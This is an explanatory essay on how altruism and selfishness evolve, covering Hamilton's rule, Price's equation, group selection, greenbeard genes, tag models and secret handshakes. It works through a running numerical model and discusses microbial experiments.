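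The two-stage argument still works if preferences did not actually start out random. The random start answers Wei Dai's puzzle by showing that selfishness can emerge without being built in at the start. Inherited preferences also keep varying, whatever they were originally, and selection acts on each new variant. The commenter on Wei Dai's post went further and said that evolution need not have happened at all, because one could call a preference selfish, even in an AI, if it would be advantageous under evolutionary pressure.

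In a single well-mixed population, the model ends in the same place wherever it starts. Suppose everyone starts out selfish, with a fitness of 1.2, and a loyal A-bearer appears by mutation. It gives its effort to the others, who give it nothing, so its fitness is only 1.0. Loyal agents can spread only if their help goes mostly to one another.

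## When groups of altruists last, and how noise and turnover break them down

Animals that cannot recognise their own type may still help it more often than they would by chance. If offspring settle near their parents, or if a group descends from a few founders, an animal's neighbours tend to resemble it, so most of the help it gives them goes to its own type. Biologists call this assortment, which is the extra probability, beyond chance, that an agent interacts with its own type. The amount of assortment that altruism needs depends on how much the giver loses by helping and how much the receiver gains.

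### Hamilton's rule

In the running model, an altruist gives its effort away and adds b = 0.3 expected offspring to others. A selfish agent keeps its effort and adds c = 0.2 to its own offspring. Suppose each agent has one neighbour who may help it. Let P(A|A) be the probability that an altruist's neighbour is an altruist, and P(A|S) the probability that a selfish agent's neighbour is an altruist. The average fitnesses are:

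- altruists: 1 + b × P(A|A)
- selfish agents: 1 + b × P(A|S) + c

Altruists leave more offspring if b × [P(A|A) − P(A|S)] is greater than c. The difference in brackets is r, the usual measure of assortment, so the condition is:

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who worked it out in the 1960s to explain help among relatives. In a well-mixed population r is 0, and altruism always loses. If altruists and selfish agents each meet only their own type, r is 1, and altruism wins whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

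Family relationships fall between these extremes. When altruists are rare, selfish agents almost never have altruistic neighbours, so r is the chance that an altruist's neighbour carries the same trait. For full siblings in a sexual species this is one half, since each has an even chance of inheriting a particular gene copy from a parent. In the running model, helping a sibling would be worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, less than the cost of 0.2, while helping an identical twin would be worth 0.3.

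The rule can give a wrong prediction when the value of help depends on how many others are helping. Suppose animals hunt in pairs, and the prey escapes unless both give chase. Chasing reduces a hunter's offspring by 0.2, and a catch adds 0.6 for each hunter. If b is what a chaser adds to the fitness of a partner that doesn't chase, then b is 0 and the rule predicts that chasing cannot spread. But if a rare chaser has an even chance of being paired with another chaser, it gains 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average, so chasing spreads. According to *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, the rule gives the correct condition for rare cooperators to spread if each further cooperator adds as much to a fellow cooperator's payoff as the first one adds to a defector's. The running model meets this requirement because an altruist's help is worth 0.3 whoever receives it.

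### Two groups of 100

Now suppose 200 agents are split into two groups of 100. Each altruist spreads its help evenly over its whole group, including itself. If p is the share of altruists in a group, every member receives 0.3p, so an altruist has fitness 1 + 0.3p and a selfish agent has fitness 1.2 + 0.3p. The table shows one generation, starting with 95 altruists in one group and 5 in the other.

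| | Altruists at the start | Altruists after 1 generation | Everyone after 1 generation | Altruists' share after 1 generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly altruists** | 95 | 122.1 | 129.5 | 94.3% |
| **Mostly selfish** | 5 | 5.1 | 120.5 | 4.2% |
| **Both groups together** | 100 | 127.2 | 250 | 50.9% |

The altruists' share falls in each group but rises overall, from 50% to 50.9%. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because the group with more altruists grows faster and so makes up more of the final total. The effect depends on a large difference between the groups. If they start with 90 and 10 altruists, the shares fall to 88.6% and 8.5%, and the overall share falls too, to 49.8%.

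George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects. For groups that start at the same size, it is:

w̄ × Δp̄ = cov(w, p) + average of (w × Δp)

Here w is the factor by which a group grows, p is its share of altruists at the start, and Δp is the change in that share. On the left, w̄ is the average growth factor and Δp̄ is the change in the altruists' share of the whole population. The covariance measures selection between groups, and it is positive when groups with a larger share of altruists grow faster. The last term measures selection within groups.

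| Altruists in the two groups at the start | Between groups | Within groups | Sum | Change in overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95 and 5** | +0.02025 | −0.0095 | +0.01075 | +0.86 points |
| **90 and 10** | +0.016 | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.16 points |

Changing the groups' shares of altruists from 95 and 5 percent to 90 and 10 percent weakens selection between groups by about a fifth and nearly doubles selection within them. Selection within groups is stronger because each group is more evenly mixed, and selfish agents can gain share only in a group that also contains altruists.

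Both terms can be written in terms of p. An altruist forgoes 0.2 offspring and gives 0.3, which is a net gain of 0.1 for its group, so a group grows by a factor of 1.2 + 0.1p. The covariance is therefore 0.1 × V, where V is the variance of p across groups. Within a group, w × Δp works out at −0.2 × p(1 − p). If p̄ is the altruists' share of the whole population, the average of p(1 − p) across groups is p̄(1 − p̄) − V, so the two terms add up to:

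0.3 × V − 0.2 × p̄(1 − p̄)

This is positive when 0.3 × V / [p̄(1 − p̄)] is greater than 0.2. The fraction V / [p̄(1 − p̄)] is r, so Price's equation gives Hamilton's rule. When two groups are the same size and altruists make up half the total, r is the squared difference between the groups' shares of altruists. Shares of 95% and 5% give r = 0.9² = 0.81 and rb = 0.243, which exceeds the cost of 0.2, but shares of 90% and 10% give r = 0.8² = 0.64 and rb = 0.192, which is too low. rb equals the cost when r = 2/3, which corresponds to shares of about 90.8% and 9.2%.

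The probabilities in Hamilton's rule give the same value of r. When the groups contain 95 and 5 altruists, the average altruist lives in a group that is 90.5% altruists, and the average selfish agent lives in one that is 9.5% altruists, so r is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81.

### Copying noise

Even a group of only altruists will eventually decay if copying is imperfect. In the running model's well-mixed population, selfish mutants that start as one agent in 1,000 make up half the population after about 48 generations if mutation happens only once. If one birth in 1,000 produces a selfish agent every generation, they reach half in about 35 generations.

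Mutation back to altruism does little to restore it, since a lone altruist among selfish agents leaves fewer offspring than they do. *Controlling evolutionary dynamics to optimize microbial bioremediation* finds the same asymmetry in a model of microbes that break down a toxin. Cells that don't make the costly enzyme can invade and displace a well-mixed population of producers at any toxin concentration, provided the two types are equally resistant. Producers cannot invade a population of non-producers.

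Small groups delay the decay by containing it. A group of 100 altruists has about 130 births in a generation, so with one faulty copy per 1,000 births, a selfish mutant appears about once every eight generations. If the mutant's line doesn't die out by chance, it makes up half the group after about 31 generations. The other groups are unaffected until they produce a selfish mutant of their own or a selfish agent arrives from outside. Every altruistic group eventually decays, but altruism can persist as long as groups start new ones, mostly from altruists, before that happens.

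### Help that fails or goes astray

Agents also make mistakes in carrying out the behaviour they inherit. How much these mistakes harm altruists depends on what happens to the effort meant for helping. An altruist that forgets to help keeps its effort and gains the 0.2. If it forgets a fraction e of the time, the average loss from helping and the average benefit are both multiplied by 1 − e, so selection is weaker but still favours the same type.

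Failed help does more harm when the giver has still spent the effort, because only the benefit shrinks. With 95 and 5 altruists in the two groups, rb is 0.243 when all help succeeds. If a fraction e of it fails, the condition becomes 0.243 × (1 − e) > 0.2, so altruists decline if more than about 17.7% of their help fails.

Help that reaches the wrong group is about twice as damaging. When an altruist in the group of 95 helps someone in the other group, the benefit moves from mostly altruistic neighbours to mostly selfish recipients. If a fraction e of all help goes to the wrong group, assortment falls from 0.81 to 0.81 × (1 − 2e), and altruists lose their advantage once e reaches about 8.8%. Both limits apply even if nobody tries to deceive the altruists.

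These limits are narrow because help in the running model adds only 1.5 times as many offspring as the helper loses. If help added 2 offspring and the helper still lost 0.2, altruists in the same two groups could waste almost 88% of their help and still spread. Parents feeding their young, or an animal whose alarm call saves several others at little risk to itself, may be closer to this case.

### Groups that mix, merge or stay apart too long

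Altruism also depends on differences between groups, which migration reduces. Suppose four randomly chosen agents from each group of 100 switch groups before anyone helps. On average, the altruists' shares of the two groups change from 95% and 5% to 91.4% and 8.6%. Then r is 0.686, rb is 0.206, and altruists still spread. If five from each group switch, the shares are 90.5% and 9.5%, rb is 0.197, and altruists decline. Merging the two groups removes the difference, and altruists fall from 50% of the population to 46% in one generation.

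Complete isolation doesn't protect the altruists either. If the groups that start with 95 and 5 altruists never exchange members, the altruists' overall share rises for eight generations, to 55.1%, then declines, and is below half by generation 15. By then the group that started with 95 altruists is nearly one third selfish, and its selfish share is still growing. But if some process re-sorted the population every generation and kept r at 0.81, altruists would keep an advantage of 0.043 offspring and continue to spread.

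Altruism therefore lasts only if new groups keep forming and some of them contain far more altruists than others. Chance can produce these differences when each group has few founders. Suppose k founders, drawn at random from the whole population, multiply equally until the group is full, and only then begin to help. On average, r is 1/k. In the running model r must exceed 2/3, so altruism spreads only if each group has a single founder. With two founders, r is 1/2, and altruists decline. If help were worth ten times its cost, altruism could spread with up to nine founders per group.

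*The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012) uses the same relation between founding group size and variance, but lets founding group size evolve. Animals that start small groups may also tend to be altruists, because altruism does best in such groups. If keeping groups small lowers fitness, this association weakens, and so does selection for the population structure that altruism needs.

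A group that grows larger must also contribute a larger share of the next generation. Suppose a food shortage cuts both groups back to 100 members after each generation, without favouring either type, so that the extra offspring produced with the altruists' help are lost to competition within the group. Groups that start with 95 and 5 altruists still end the generation at 94.3% and 4.2%, but because they are now the same size, the overall share of altruists falls from 50% to 49.2%.

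### Many groups that split and die

An example with two groups can show how altruists gain in a single generation, but not whether one altruistic mutant could take over a large population. Traulsen and Nowak (2006) studied that question in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, using a simple model in which both individuals and groups reproduce.

The population consists of m groups, each with at most n members. At each step one individual reproduces, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. The offspring joins its parent's group. If the group then has more than n members, it may split in two, and another group, chosen at random, dies out. If it doesn't split, a random member of the group dies. An altruist loses c in payoff and provides a benefit b, which the rest of its group shares. Groups with many altruists grow faster, so they split more often.

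Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours altruists if:

b/c > 1 + n/m

"Favours" here means that a single altruistic mutant is more likely to take over the whole population than a mutant whose behaviour makes no difference. The condition assumes weak selection, many large groups, and splitting so rare that one type takes over a group before it splits.

Under these assumptions, altruism must take over the population in two steps. The mutant's descendants must take over its group, and then that group's descendants must take over the population. If altruism had no effect, the chances of these steps would be 1/n and 1/m. Altruism lowers the chance of the first step by a proportion that depends on c × n. A group of altruists reproduces faster than a selfish group by b − c, which raises the chance of the second step by a proportion that depends on (b − c) × m. Altruism is favoured overall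 if (b − c) × m is greater than c × n, and dividing both sides by c × m gives the condition.

In the running model b/c is 1.5, so there must be more than twice as many groups as there are members in each. With 100 members per group, there would have to be more than 200 groups. This is only a rough guide, because effects of 0.2 and 0.3 offspring are too large to count as weak selection.

Migration makes the condition harder to satisfy. If λ is the chance that a new offspring moves to another group, and s is the chance that an overfull group splits, the condition becomes:

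b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/s

With 1,000 groups of 100, n/m is 0.1, so λ/s must be below 0.4. This allows roughly two migrants for every five splits.

Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, analysed a more conventional life cycle, in which all adults reproduce at once and then die. They obtained the same condition with 2nλ in place of λ/s. With 1,000 groups of 100 and b/c = 1.5, altruism spreads only if fewer than one individual in 500 migrates each generation. In the two-group example, altruism could survive four movers in 100 because the groups started out very different. In this model, the differences have to arise by chance, and migration reduces them every generation.

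The result also depends on which groups compete. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that in existing models of group selection, including Traulsen and Nowak's, every group competes equally with every other. If a growing group instead mostly displaced neighbours that had recently split from it, altruistic groups would often replace other altruistic groups. Lehmann and colleagues describe a similar problem among individuals. When all adults die after reproducing and their offspring compete locally, competition between relatives can completely cancel the benefit of helping.

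Whether altruism lasts also depends on which groups die out. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, altruistic and selfish groups are equally likely to die out, and altruists gain only because their groups split more often. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) makes extinction selective instead, which gives altruism a second advantage between groups if selfish groups are more likely to die out. In *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, a 2026 model, groups with more cooperators are also more likely to survive, but the emergence of cheaters can sometimes be essential to the cooperators' long-term survival, so a selfish mutant does not always lead to its group's extinction.

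### Bacteria in 288 wells

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) reproduced the two-group effect with two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that they engineered. Producers make a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance. Non-producers carry the resistance gene but don't make the molecule, so they rely on producers to switch it on. The experimenters marked the producers with a fluorescent protein to count them.

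The experimenters mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to all producers, and grew each mixture in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers within the mixtures, but mixtures that started with more producers grew larger. The correlation between a mixture's initial share of producers and its final size was 0.988 over 21 trials. When the experimenters pooled the ten mixtures that contained both strains, the overall share of producers had risen by 10.5 percentage points on average.

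In that test the experimenters chose the differences between groups themselves, but in the next they let chance create them. They diluted an equal mixture of the strains so heavily that each of 288 wells received only a few founding cells, which made some wells rich in producers and others poor. Producers increased overall if the average number of founders was small enough. They then started again with 10% producers and an average of two to three founders per well, and after each round they pooled the wells and diluted the mixture again. After five rounds, more than 95% of the cells were producers.

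With two or three founders per well, the bacteria met a condition that the running model meets only with one. The benefit in the model is modest, whereas producers in the antibiotic made a large difference to how much a whole well grew. The result also depended on timing. If the cultures had grown until they ran out of resources, a well that started with 20% producers would have ended up about as large as one that started with 80%. Producers would then have had no advantage between groups, as in the groups cut back to 100. Without the repeated pooling and dilution, non-producers would have kept increasing their share of each well.

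The experiment shows that the mechanism works in real cells, but not how often it operates in nature. Chuang and colleagues chose an engineered system partly because it had no evolutionary history. Wild producers may have evolved other ways to limit non-producers, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of grouping.

### When cheats take over

Bastiaans and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, let a fungus evolve for 31 generations. Each generation grew for three days and produced about 100 million spores, of which the experimenters moved 1% to a fresh tube. Eight lines began with a standard laboratory strain, whose germinating spores can fuse and mix their nuclei in one colony. Eight others began with a mutant that cannot fuse, so each individual's nuclei stayed separate.

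Fusion lowers relatedness within a fungal colony. A nucleus that gets into more than its share of the spores can then spread even if the colony produces fewer spores in total. Such cheats evolved under low relatedness. They succeeded by fusing with nuclei that did not cheat, so in lines without fusion they had none to exploit. They closely resemble the running model's selfish mutant, which does well only while others still help it.

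The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* also cooperates. When food runs out, its cells gather into a fruiting body, where some die to form a stalk and the rest become spores. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* re-examines lines that had evolved while experimenters kept relatedness low by mixing the cells. Many clones in these lines could no longer build fruiting bodies alone. In tests of a small number of such clones, 75% cheated their ancestors, and total spore production fell as the clones became more common in a mixture. Being unable to fruit alone had not hurt these clones as the lines evolved, because continual mixing always gave them other clones to exploit.

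But success under low relatedness is not always due to cheating. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* describes an earlier selection experiment in which three amoeba strains increased when relatedness was low. The experimenters then mixed each of these strains with the five that had declined, and measured its share of the cells before fruiting and of the spores afterwards. A cheat should have made up a larger share of the spores than of the cells, but all three strains showed a slight, statistically insignificant decrease.

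The spread of cheats does not always ruin the population, either. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* studied yeast in which cooperators make an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell and cheats lack the gene for it. Cheats spread until only a small fraction of the cells were cooperators, but the population was less than 10% smaller than one made up entirely of cooperators. The mixed population was less resilient, though, so a disturbance that a population of cooperators could survive might destroy it. In the running model, average fitness falls by a similar proportion, from 1.3 to 1.2, when everyone becomes selfish.

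*Microbial Primer* describes a "very repeatable pattern" across experiments where cooperators and cheats compete over a public good. Cooperators win when relatedness is high, and cheats win when it is low. Outside the laboratory, *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota* (Simonet and McNally, 2021) compared species of human gut bacteria and found that relatedness predicts how many cooperative genes a species carries. This comparison cannot show that relatedness caused the difference, but it agrees with experiments that changed relatedness directly.

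### Kin selection and group selection

Biologists have argued for decades about how to describe these results. Some say altruism spreads by kin selection, because altruists help relatives who carry the same genes, and others say it spreads by group selection, because groups with more altruists outgrow or outlast the rest. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) traces the dispute to early explanations in which animals acted for the good of their group or species. Critics in the 1960s, especially George Williams and John Maynard Smith, replied that selfish individuals would usually take over altruistic groups from within. They thought selection between groups could outweigh this only under restrictive conditions, such as small groups and little migration.

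Later theorists of group selection accepted this criticism and weighed selection within groups against selection between them, as Price's equation does. Many biologists then concluded that group selection and kin selection are the same. Traulsen and Nowak disagreed, and challenged defenders of kin selection to derive the condition the pair had found. They doubted that the usual methods could do it, because these rest on ideas of evolutionary stability that are not decisive in finite populations.

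Lehmann and colleagues answered the challenge about finite populations by deriving exactly the same condition from kin selection. Members of a group in Traulsen and Nowak's model are relatives, because offspring usually stay where they are born. Between splits, one lineage takes over each group, so all its members share a single ancestor and relatedness within the group is 1. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that group selection is not a separate mechanism, and that presenting it as one would "only bring confusion". Kin selection is enough to predict when altruism spreads in this model, without a separate theory of group selection.

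Martins and Nomura stress, however, that the terms of the Price equation do not by themselves show at what level selection acts. Suppose 95 fast runners live in one group and 5 in another. Running fast gives a runner 0.1 more offspring and does nothing for anyone else. The group with more runners grows faster, and the between-group term is 0.02025, the same as for the altruists. Yet no runner benefits from living among other runners, so it would be odd to say that selection favours running because of what it does for groups.

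Contextual analysis distinguishes the two cases by estimating separately how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and on the make-up of its group. For altruists, the individual effect is −0.2, and the effect of moving from a group with no altruists to one with only altruists is +0.3. For runners, the individual effect is +0.1 and the group has no effect. Defenders of group selection can fairly reply to Lehmann and colleagues that one can know when a trait spreads without knowing how it spreads.

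Most researchers who discuss the issue take a position between these two. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of such models, 68 of which discussed whether the approaches are equivalent. Only three rejected equivalence outright, and 12 accepted it without qualification. Another 14 accepted that the approaches were mathematically equivalent but not that their explanations were, and 39 said the answer depended on the case. One author classified all the studies, so the counts may partly reflect his judgement, but outright rejection was clearly rare.

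The choice of description matters more when the question is what evolved creatures want. "For the good of the group" and "for the good of my type" suggest different preferences, which can lead to different behaviour. In the earlier example, one group has 90 altruists and the other has 10. If the altruists know the make-up of their own group and want it to grow, they will give in both groups, since giving adds 0.3 offspring to the group and keeping adds only 0.2. Their overall share will then fall to 49.8%, as before.

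Now suppose they want there to be more altruists, a type-loyal preference. In the group with 90, an altruist's help adds 0.27 offspring to altruists, more than the 0.2 it would add by keeping its effort, so it helps. In the group with 10, its help would add only 0.03 to altruists, so it keeps its effort. The overall share of these agents rises to 50.7%, although the total population grows slightly less. Selection in this case favours loyalty to the type over loyalty to the group, but only among agents who can tell how many of their neighbours share their type. A selfish agent would gain by making them overestimate that number.

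## What happens when altruists cannot reliably recognise one another

Altruists that can recognise their own type don't need family ties or separate groups. If each checks a recipient before helping, they can help mostly one another even in a fully mixed population. In the running model, loyal agents help only agents with the visible trait A, but this includes impostors, which are selfish agents that show the same trait. To exclude impostors, loyal agents would have to notice some other difference, such as a slightly different smell or call.

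### How accurate recognition has to be

Altruists mean to help only their own type. Recognition accuracy, q, is the share of that help they withhold from impostors. If q is 0.9, an impostor gets a tenth of the help an altruist gets.

A rare impostor lives almost entirely among altruists. Beyond the one offspring that every agent has, each type gains:

- altruist: 0.3
- impostor: 0.2 + (1 − q) × 0.3

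If altruists withhold half of the help an impostor would otherwise receive, the impostor gains 0.35 and spreads. If they withhold 80%, it gains 0.26 and declines. With a benefit of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2, the two types gain equally when the fraction withheld, q, is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, and altruists resist the impostor only if q is higher. For any benefit b and cost c, the condition is qb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with recognition accuracy in place of assortment. If help were worth ten times its cost, altruists could resist impostors by withholding just over a tenth of it.

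The threshold is two thirds only if impostors are rare, checking uses no resources, and altruists never refuse one another by mistake. If any one of these conditions fails, the threshold rises.

When impostors are common, altruists have fewer fellow altruists to help them. Suppose impostors make up a share s of the population, and altruists save the effort of any help they withhold. Altruists then do better than impostors only if q, the share of help they withhold from impostors, exceeds 0.2 / (0.3 − 0.1s). This threshold is 80% when half the population are impostors and about 95% when nine tenths are. Altruists who withhold 80% of the help can therefore resist a single impostor, but not an influx that makes impostors the majority.

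If checking reduces each altruist's offspring by 0.05, q must exceed 83.3% for altruists to resist even a rare impostor. If it reduces them by 0.1, even perfect recognition gives altruists no advantage. Selection also works against checking while there are no impostors, because an altruist that helps everyone without checking has more offspring than one that checks. Few altruists may still be checking by the time an impostor appears.

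### When altruists refuse one another

A check that catches impostors will usually turn away some altruists too. Suppose altruists mistakenly withhold a fraction f of the help they mean to give each other. The effect of these mistakes depends on what happens to the withheld effort.

If the giver keeps the effort, an altruist gains 0.3 × (1 − f) from others and 0.2 × f from its own effort, so altruists resist a rare impostor if q is greater than 2/3 + f/3. But sometimes the giver cannot recover the effort, for example because it has already carried food to a neighbour and the food spoils. In that case the altruist gains only 0.3 × (1 − f), and q must be greater than 2/3 + f.

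| Help wrongly withheld from altruists | q needed if the giver keeps the effort | q needed if the effort is lost |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| **10%** | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| **20%** | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| **30%** | 76.7% | 96.7% |

A stricter check can therefore be worse than a lax one. Suppose a strict check withholds 90% of the help from impostors and 30% from altruists, while a lax check withholds 70% and 2%. If givers save the effort when help is withheld, both checks protect the altruists, and the strict one gives them the larger advantage. If the effort is lost, the strict check fails because it would need to withhold 96.7% of the help from impostors, while the lax one narrowly succeeds. In that case, if altruists lose more than a third of the help they should receive from one another, even a check that withholds all help from impostors cannot protect them.

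### Greenbeards

W. D. Hamilton described the simplest biological form of recognition in 1964, and Richard Dawkins later named it after a green beard. *Selfish genetic elements*, a review, defines a greenbeard as a gene, or a set of closely linked genes, that gives its carriers a visible label, enables them to recognise the label in others and makes them behave altruistically towards those who have it. As *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* recounts, Hamilton saw that selection can favour such a gene even when the helper and the recipient are not kin. Two strangers with green beards may share almost no other genes, but sharing the one that produces the help is enough for it to spread.

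A mutant that grows the beard but doesn't help undermines this arrangement. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* points out that selection favours such a mutant because it receives help without giving any. In the running model, this mutant is the selfish A-bearer, an impostor with q = 0.

Biologists usually avoid the problem by assuming that one gene, or a very tightly linked set, produces both the beard and the help. Sexual reproduction would soon separate two unlinked genes. Suppose the genes for the beard and for helping are on different chromosomes, and an offspring has an even chance of inheriting each one from either parent. If a parent with both genes mates with a parent with neither, half of their bearded offspring will not help. A single gene makes this separation harder, but few genes are likely to make their carriers grow a beard, recognise it in others and help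 those who have it, so biologists expected greenbeards to be rare.

Biologists have found several candidates for genes whose carriers recognise and favour one another. In the red fire ant, workers with one version of a block of linked genes kill queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell. These workers favour fellow carriers by removing their rivals, whereas altruists in the model used in this report give something up to help.

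The social amoeba from the previous section, *Dictyostelium discoideum*, is closer to the model because about 20% of the cells in a fruiting body die to form its stalk. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes two candidate greenbeards in this species. One is *csaA*, a gene that makes cells stick together. Cells with the gene cooperate with one another, and cells without it cheat. This sign is difficult to fake because the same protein identifies a cell and attaches it to others. But *csaA* is an imperfect greenbeard because natural populations do not contain different versions of it for cells to tell apart. Many other candidates also lack at least one of the properties in the definition.

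The University of Manchester's *Dawkins' fabled cooperative gene discovered in microbes* describes a gene that produces a range of "beard colours" in a social microbe, so cells can distinguish their own variant from many others. Having many colours may also let altruists change their sign after impostors have copied it.

### Tags and tolerance

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated altruists with an arbitrary, heritable marker called a tag. Each of 100 agents had a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. An agent donated to another it met if their tags differed by no more than its own tolerance. Each donation reduced the giver's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1.

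In each generation, every agent had three chances to donate to a randomly chosen partner. The program then compared each agent with another chosen at random and gave an offspring to the one with the higher score. One offspring in ten received a new random tag, and one in ten received a slightly altered tolerance. Agents had no memory of earlier meetings and could not expect a donation in return. Even so, they donated in an average of 73.6% of meetings over 30 runs of 30,000 generations.

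In a typical run, about 67% of meetings led to a donation at first, because the agents started with high tolerances. Less tolerant agents received more than they gave, so they became more common, and by generation 70 the donation rate had fallen to 43%. A few small groups happened to have similar tags and low tolerances. Their members helped one another and multiplied until one group made up 75–80% of the population.

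No cluster lasted indefinitely. When there were few outsiders with similar tags, agents lost little by being tolerant, so mutation gradually raised the average tolerance in a dominant cluster from 0.010 to 0.027. Eventually a mutant appeared whose tag was close enough to attract donations but whose tolerance was too narrow for it to return them. It left many offspring, which inherited its tag and donated to one another, and this new cluster replaced the old one. The altruists had become vulnerable because they were less discriminating, even though checking tags carried no penalty.

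Cooperation in this simulation depended on frequent meetings and on donors giving up little to help. With one or two chances to donate per generation, agents donated in less than 5% of meetings. With three chances, the rate stayed above 73% while donors gave up no more than 0.3 of what recipients gained, then fell to 24.7% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6. In the running model, helpers give up two thirds of what recipients gain, so tags alone would probably not sustain cooperation under these rules.

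### The agents that could not refuse

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that the simulation had excluded the most obvious cheat, an agent that has the same tag as others but does not donate to them. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always had to donate to each other. This was like assuming that a greenbeard gene could never lose its helping effect. Since up to 97% of the agents in a dominant cluster had the same tag, most of the population could not refuse to donate to each other.

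Roberts and Sherratt repeated the simulation but let tolerance fall slightly below zero, which created agents that never donated. The average donation rate fell from 73.6% to 1.48%. Once agents with identical tags could refuse, each pair faced a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared tag no longer showed that the other agent would help.

In their reply to Roberts and Sherratt, Riolo and colleagues confirmed this result but argued that the modified rules too often produced agents that never donate. The original settings support this argument. For a parent with a tolerance of 0.010, about 16% of changes would make an offspring's tolerance negative. Since one offspring in ten has a changed tolerance, about 1.6% would never donate. In the running model's example of copying noise, only 0.1% of births produced a selfish agent.

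When Riolo and colleagues made refusal a separate inherited trait, cooperation emerged again, in amounts that depended on factors such as the cost of donating and how often refusers arose. They agreed with their critics that impostors can invade any particular cluster, but argued that cooperation persists across the population because new clusters of more reliable altruists replace the ruined ones. The criticism still removes the main evidence for the original 73.6% figure, which depended on agents that had to help their exact matches.

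In *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, Jansen and van Baalen (2006) found that changing tags can sustain altruism even when agents are free not to help. They modelled a population in which most offspring stay near their parents, and varied how closely the genes for altruism and beard colour, the tag, were linked. When offspring always inherited the two together, the population was highly unstable and lost its altruists. When the link was loose, many colours coexisted and altruism could persist, even with little spatial structure.

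This is surprising, because biologists had assumed that greenbeards needed tight linkage. But loose linkage lets altruists acquire new colours. Once a colour is common, selfish agents with that colour have many altruists to exploit. If an altruist's offspring has a rare colour, its descendants have a chance to multiply before impostors appear. A new colour also begins with a single bearer, so if that bearer is an altruist, the first group to share the colour consists of its altruistic descendants. In the previous section's model of groups that form by chance, altruism spread only when each group had a single founder.

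When an altruist's colour changes, its preference must change too. An agent with a fixed loyalty would keep helping bearers of its old colour, as it would when the marker A mutated into A′. When colours change, selection therefore favours an indexical preference for more bearers of whatever colour the agent itself has. The agents in Riolo and colleagues' model follow a rule of this kind, since each compares a stranger's tag with its own.

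### The secret handshake

Tags can also help altruists become established. A lone altruist among selfish agents helps them and gets nothing in return, but one that had a new tag and helped only others with the same tag would spend no effort on helping until it met one.

*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson 1990) used this idea to show how mutants can move a population out of a bad equilibrium. Suppose players meet in pairs and each chooses Low or High. Each gets 1 if both choose Low, 2 if both choose High, and 0 if their choices differ. If everyone else chooses Low, a player who chooses High gets 0, so Low is evolutionarily stable even though everyone would do better under High.

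Now a mutant appears with a signal that doesn't affect payoffs, which Robson called a secret handshake. It chooses High when its opponent gives the signal and Low otherwise. If mutants make up a share x of the population, they average 1 × (1 − x) + 2 × x = 1 + x, while the others get 1. Mutants never do worse than the others and do better whenever they meet one another, so they take over. Copying the signal but choosing Low would be pointless, because the copier would get 0 against a mutant, which would choose High. The population therefore stays at the better convention.

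In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the handshake works only for a time. Handshakers defect against strangers and cooperate with one another, so with the payoffs from the first section they average 1 + 2x, where x is their share of the population, while ordinary defectors get 1. But once handshakers are common, a forger who gives the signal and then defects gets 5 against each handshaker, while handshakers get only 3 from one another. Forgers spread until everyone gives the signal and defects, which returns the average payoff to 1. Robson concluded that evolution can reach the better outcome in a one-shot dilemma only temporarily. He thought that cooperation was ultimately inevitable in the repeated dilemma, where players meet again and can respond to earlier defections.

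The handshake also needs a signal that nobody else is using. Heller and Mohlin (2015) explain in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that mutants cannot identify one another if the existing population already uses every available signal. Mutants may also fail if the existing population responds to an unfamiliar signal in a way that leaves them worse off. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) similarly notes that talk before a game changes the possible stable outcomes very little if the list of signals is finite and sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff, because the existing population may already send every signal. A new signal that slightly lowers the sender's payoff can let cooperators enter the population, but in some games they succeed only until "defective handshakers" copy the signal.

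### How fast forgeries spread

In the running model, forgery spreads much faster than the handshake it exploits. Suppose handshakers with a new sign make up a share x of an otherwise selfish population and meet others at random. They give their effort only when they meet someone with the sign, so their average fitness is 1.2 + 0.1x, against 1.2 for everyone else. If x is one in a thousand, their advantage is 0.0001 offspring. They would need about 12,000 generations to make up half the population, and they would probably die out by chance first. Starting from the same share, perfect forgers would make up half of a handshaking population in just under fifty generations, as selfish mutants would among loyal agents.

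Handshakers do much better if they can seek one another out. If each always finds another handshaker to help, their fitness is 1.3 from the start, and they reach half the population in about 86 generations. A handshake among neighbours or relatives would fall somewhere between these cases, so recognition works best alongside the family ties and groups it might seem to replace.

Because the handshake's initial advantage is small, a slight loss of fitness can also prevent it from spreading. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a mutant that treats strangers one way and its own kind another is more complex than one that always makes the same choice. If that complexity reduces fitness, handshakers cannot invade a population of simpler individuals when they are very rare. In the running model, with random meetings, a loss of 0.01 offspring would stop them unless they already made up more than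 a tenth of the population.

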